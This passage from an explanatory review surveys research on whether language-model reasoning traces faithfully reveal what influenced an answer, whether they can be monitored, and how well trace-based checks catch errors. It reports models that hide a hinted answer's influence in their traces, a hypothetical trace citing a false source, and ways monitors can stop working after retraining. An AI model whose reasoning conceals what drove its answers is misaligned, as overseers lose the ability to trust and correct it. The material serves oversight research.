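The researchers then had each model rewrite its unfaithful traces to mention the hint's influence, and trained it on the rewritten traces. On kinds of hint absent from training, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose to 61% and the largest model's to 70%. Small models can learn to disclose much more than they normally do, though larger ones seem to gain more. The training may not carry over to every kind of influence, since the largest model's score rose only from 53% to 57% when hints were against an option instead of for one.

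### What an unmentioned hint can still do

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue against calling a trace unfaithful just because it omits a hint. They tested ordinary Llama and Gemma models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the trace didn't mention the hint. They then asked whether the hint still influenced the answer through those traces.

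Let $P$ be the probability of the hinted option, $x$ the question and $h$ the hint. Let $t$ be the trace written without the hint, and $t_h$ the trace written with it.

$$\text{direct effect} = P(x + h,\, t) - P(x,\, t)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P(x,\, t_h) - P(x,\, t)$$

The indirect effect measures how the model's answer changes when it gets the hint-influenced trace but not the hint. In the invented example, it is the rise in the probability of "New York" when the model reads the argument about cold winters without the professor's opinion. With hints from a professor, this effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets. These small models' answers therefore depended on traces that didn't disclose the hint. Part of the effect may again come from the model copying an answer stated in the trace.

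Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions occur because traces are incomplete summaries. When they drew 16 traces per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90% in Gemma 3 4B, though it stayed below 50% in the two Llama models. Even so, a reader who sees only one trace will usually not learn about the hint. If each trace independently has a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of the 16 will do so about 89% of the time.

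The language model that checked for mentions was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the traces that mentioned a hint, and 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned one. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only traces with none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Should anyone read a trace as thought?

Many researchers treat traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model.

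Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that readers shouldn't take "wait" and "aha" as signs of a mental state. They say these words imitate the way people write when they work through a problem, and that any resemblance to real reasoning may be accidental. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) likewise denies that traces have a meaning users can rely on, though it accepts that they improve performance.

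Their best evidence comes from models trained to find paths through mazes. The training traces recorded the steps of a standard search algorithm, so software could check every step the models wrote. The validity of a trace was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. The researchers then trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so that each trace described the wrong maze. Accuracy stayed high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. In a separate experiment, Llama and Qwen models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers outperformed those trained on correct traces.

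This shows that a trace can help a model without making sense to a reader. But a model trained on swapped traces may learn to ignore their content, so the result doesn't show that models normally do so. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gained a great deal from their own traces but little or nothing from a trace for another question.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that "aha" can't mark a sudden change inside a model, because the model has no internal state like the one that changes when a person has an insight. The probe results in *Reasoning Theater* complicate this argument. On a question about Python, R1 favoured an answer that was right for Python 2 until it wrote in its trace that the question was about Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Something measurable can therefore change along with the text, although the timing was inconsistent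 across models and tests.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation group METR argues that traces may contain enough information to monitor a model, even if they are not complete accounts of its reasoning. METR treats the trace as a scratchpad, which should be most informative when a model can't do the task without it. Most hints in earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down.

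METR gave large models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues that often took some reasoning to use. One clue hid the answer in a short calculation inside a software update. Among 21,272 traces where the model needed to write out its reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read traces without seeing the prompts and correctly identified 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and 96.2% of the cases where it had not.

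These results use a generous definition of disclosure. Suppose a clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. If a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, its trace would pass because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, models often failed even on complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them.

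METR's argument might apply even more strongly to small models, since they can do less without writing out the steps, but METR tested only large ones. Xin concludes that small models depend less on their steps, which suggests the argument applies less strongly to them.

Neither side's main experiments show how to interpret "wait" in a trace. The maze traces recorded a search algorithm and contained no expressions of doubt, while METR's judges looked for calculations and mentions of the clue. Writing "wait" can be a habit from training and still be informative, if the model has learned to do it more often when its answer is unsettled. The results from R1 and GPT-OSS are consistent with this.

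Reasoning traces can mislead people. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which participants couldn't check the answers themselves. Those who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

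## How many errors would a check on the trace catch?

A check on the trace might catch about 60% of a model's errors if someone reviews about 30% of its answers. That estimate combines results from seven models, most of them large, and no one has reported the same figure for a small model alone. People who read traces without such a check can do worse, and a confident tone makes them less likely to report errors. A check for doubt misses errors the model states confidently, and it can stop working when a developer retrains the model.

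### Accepting some answers and passing on the rest

In selective answering, a system accepts some of a model's answers and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and accuracy at a given coverage counts only those answers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{all answers}} \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{accepted and right}}{\text{accepted}}$$

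Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a check for self-doubt in its reasoning traces flags 60% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 600 | 80 | 680 |
| Flagged | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| All answers | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The check accepts 68% of answers, and 88% of those are correct, compared with 80% of all answers. But 80 errors still get through, and reviewers see five right answers for every three wrong ones. The check's AUROC is 0.675, similar to what Devic and colleagues found for trace length in 7-billion-parameter models.

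The benefit also depends on who reviews the flagged answers. A perfect reviewer would raise the accuracy of the whole system to 92%. A stronger model helps only if it gets more than 200 of the 320 flagged questions right, because the first model already got 200 right. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) shows that a larger model may not help. A small model trained for the task was 92.7% accurate, while the larger Gemma 4 31B was 87.5% accurate. Gemma corrected the small model's answer on only 37 of the 1,218 questions, so even perfect deferral would have added 3 points. With another version of the small model, sending Gemma 10% of the questions lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

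### SELFDOUBT as a filter

Pandey and colleagues built a two-stage policy on their SELFDOUBT score. The first stage accepts answers whose traces contain no hedges. The second stage scores the rest using the ratio of hedges to checks and the model's stated confidence, and accepts answers that score at least the average for that model's 90 calibration traces.

Across seven models and three benchmarks, the policy accepted 70.7% of answers with an accuracy of 89.7%, which is 9.2 points higher than accepting every answer. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag about 122 of the 195 wrong ones (63%) and about 171 right ones. The invented check above is therefore fairly realistic.

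Stated confidence alone gives much of this performance without reading the trace. Among answers whose traces contained hedges, it had an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.698 for the ratio alone and 0.757 for the combined score.

Pandey and colleagues don't report the policy's coverage or accuracy separately for each model, so its effect on Qwen3-4B, the smallest, is unknown. The first stage would do little for that model, because only about 4% of its traces contain no hedges. The paper does report how well each score ranks the small models' answers for selective answering, which the table shows as percent accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage.

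| Model and benchmark | Ratio and confidence | Ratio | Stated confidence | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BIG-Bench Hard | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92.1 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 86.0 | 85.9 | 74.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 86.2 | 87.2 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, BIG-Bench Hard | 96.5 | 94.9 | 95.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, GPQA-Diamond | 81.3 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | 93.0 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 87.8 |

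The trace helps most on GPQA, where Qwen3-4B's stated confidence predicts errors poorly and the ratio does 11 points better. On BIG-Bench Hard, all four scores give similar results for this model.

The calibration traces came from the same benchmarks as the test questions. On harder questions, more traces would probably score below the calibration average, so the policy would send more answers for review than its users had planned.

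### Sending long traces to a person

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested a simpler rule that uses only response length. They gave three large reasoning models 500 of the hardest MATH problems and deferred the longest 10% of responses to a human expert.

Deferring 7.5% of the problems cut the error rate of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 from about 3% to 1%. The same level of deferral cut DeepSeek-R1's error rate by about 2 points, from 5.8%, and deferring 20% cut it to 3%. Deferral did not lower the error rate of OpenAI's o3. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimized o3's reasoning in ways that weakened the link between response length and uncertainty. o3's responses averaged 2,200 tokens, compared with about 10,000 for the other two models.

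The Qwen3 result depends on very few errors. The model got 14 of the 500 problems wrong, and the rule caught about ten of them by deferring 37 or 38 problems. The researchers also used an imaginary human expert, who they assumed answered instantly and never made mistakes. This assumption doesn't affect the error rates, which cover only the answers the system accepted. But Zellinger and Thomson point out that real experts may also struggle with the deferred problems.

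A rule based on length works only after the model has spent a long time reasoning. The researchers therefore tried putting a faster model without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model, R1. Depending on its confidence, Llama answered the question, passed it to R1 or sent it straight to the expert. When Llama handled 60% of the questions without R1, the average response time fell by 36.5%. Accuracy, averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 96% to 91%. The time saved was less than expected because Llama kept the easy questions and left R1 with those that needed long traces.

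No comparable test of length-based deferral used a small model, but *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral based on a small model's activations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on graded answers so that a probe at the last token of an answer could predict whether it was right. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, deferring 8.7% of answers removed 32% of the errors, nearly four times as many as random deferral would. That raises accuracy from 85.7% on all answers to about 89% on the accepted ones. The researchers compared the probe with other confidence scores, but not with trace length or words of doubt.

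### Learning which explanations go with errors

A check can also learn its warning signs from graded examples. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, four large models labelled teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons with one of six "talk moves", such as restating a student's answer or pressing for reasoning. The models also wrote a short explanation for each label. Trained educators had labelled the same remarks, so the researchers could mark each of the models' 30,300 labels as right or wrong.

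The researchers trained a classifier on the words in 24,190 of the explanations and tested it on the other 6,110. It correctly classified 81.1% of the test labels as right or wrong, with a precision of 0.807 and a recall of 0.854. The paper is inconsistent about whether that recall is the share of wrong labels caught or of right labels kept. The published figures imply that the classifier caught 85% of the wrong labels in the first case and 76% in the second. Either way, accepting only the labels it classified as right would raise accuracy from roughly 50% to just over 80%.

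Explanations of wrong labels were usually longer than explanations of right labels, and contained more tentative words and more words such as "think" and "realize". The use of contrasting words such as "but" did not differ clearly between the two.

Many of the most useful words did not express doubt. For the restating move, "verbatim" and "exactly" were signs of a right label, while "clarify" and "rephrase" were signs of a wrong one. An explanation in which the teacher rephrases an answer contradicts the label, because restating means repeating the student's words. So the classifier could catch some confident errors, but only for the labels it had learned.

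These explanations are short justifications of a label, not reasoning traces, and none came from a small model. The random split may also have put different models' explanations of the same remark in both the training and test sets, which would make the classifier look better than it is.

### What people notice when they read the reasoning

A developer could show the reasoning to users instead of checking it automatically. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and moral verdict. The researchers had either left the reasoning intact or altered it by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated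 from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Most participants didn't notice when a step was missing, perhaps because some steps seemed too obvious to need stating. Those who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 given by those who saw reasoning without one. Those who noticed an error gave an average rating of 1.99.

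People also seemed to judge the reasoning by its conclusion. When there was no planted error, 4% of them reported one if the verdict matched the benchmark's answer, compared with 27% if it didn't.

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in one version and "definitely" in another. The share of participants who reported an error was 50.4% with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral one and 40.5% with a confident one. Trust hardly changed, at 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70. These shares seem to include responses to reasoning without planted errors, because they average 46%, while about 58% of people reported an error when there was one. Part of the drop with a confident tone could therefore come from fewer false alarms.

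Long traces from reasoning models may affect readers differently than these short, polished explanations do. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used real DeepSeek-R1 traces for difficult entrance-exam problems. The participants were high-school graduates who mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly.

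| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper, full traces made people more likely to accept right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion, at least for full traces, that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. They also conflict with the earlier study that Kambhampati and colleagues describe, in which traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences are uncertain.

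Even so, readers who saw a trace rejected only 46% of wrong answers, and they also rejected 25% of right ones. The invented doubt check would catch more errors for the same number of false alarms. People rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, which suggests that a critique written for the reader may be more useful than the trace.

### Errors that get through

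A check for doubt can't catch an error if the model expresses no doubt, and the model may seem more confident the longer it reasons. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) tracked a small on-device model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own answer. On GSM8K problems that the model got wrong, average perplexity fell as the trace got longer. A rule that deferred high-perplexity answers would have caught these errors partway through the trace but missed them at the end. The paper proposes stopping the reasoning earlier and tuning the stopping and deferral rules together.

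A check tuned on one model may also fail on another. In the classroom study, errors by GPT-5 and o3 were easier to detect than those by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, possibly because Claude's wrong explanations read more like its right ones. Pandey and colleagues found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6's own phrase lists with their general starting lists lowered the ratio's AUROC on MMLU-Pro from 0.834 to 0.700.

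Length cut-offs have the same problem. Braun and colleagues pooled traces from three models and found that the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. But the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped substantially, and on TriviaQA the models differed visibly in their usual trace length. A single cut-off for all three would flag many right answers from the model that writes the most and miss wrong answers from the one that writes the least.

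Further training can cause the same mismatch within one model. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that reasoning training makes models write more words of hesitation and checking, even on trivial questions. A check tuned before that training could therefore flag more right answers afterwards. Developers also train models to write less, and *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes three ways to do so: capping the length of training responses, rewarding responses for matching a requested length, and penalizing those that are long compared with other attempts. If a model learns to match a requested length, its trace length will partly reflect the request instead of its uncertainty. The paper finds that such training doesn't always make traces less faithful or harder to monitor, but an old length cut-off can become useless even if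 the traces remain faithful.

Suppose retraining makes the model in the invented example sound surer without making it more accurate, so that the check flags only 30% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The errors getting through would rise from 80 to 140, and accuracy among the accepted answers would fall from 88% to 84%. This might still look like an improvement, because reviewers would get 140 answers instead of 320. Someone would have to grade a random sample of the accepted answers to discover the problem, since the flagged ones alone wouldn't reveal it.
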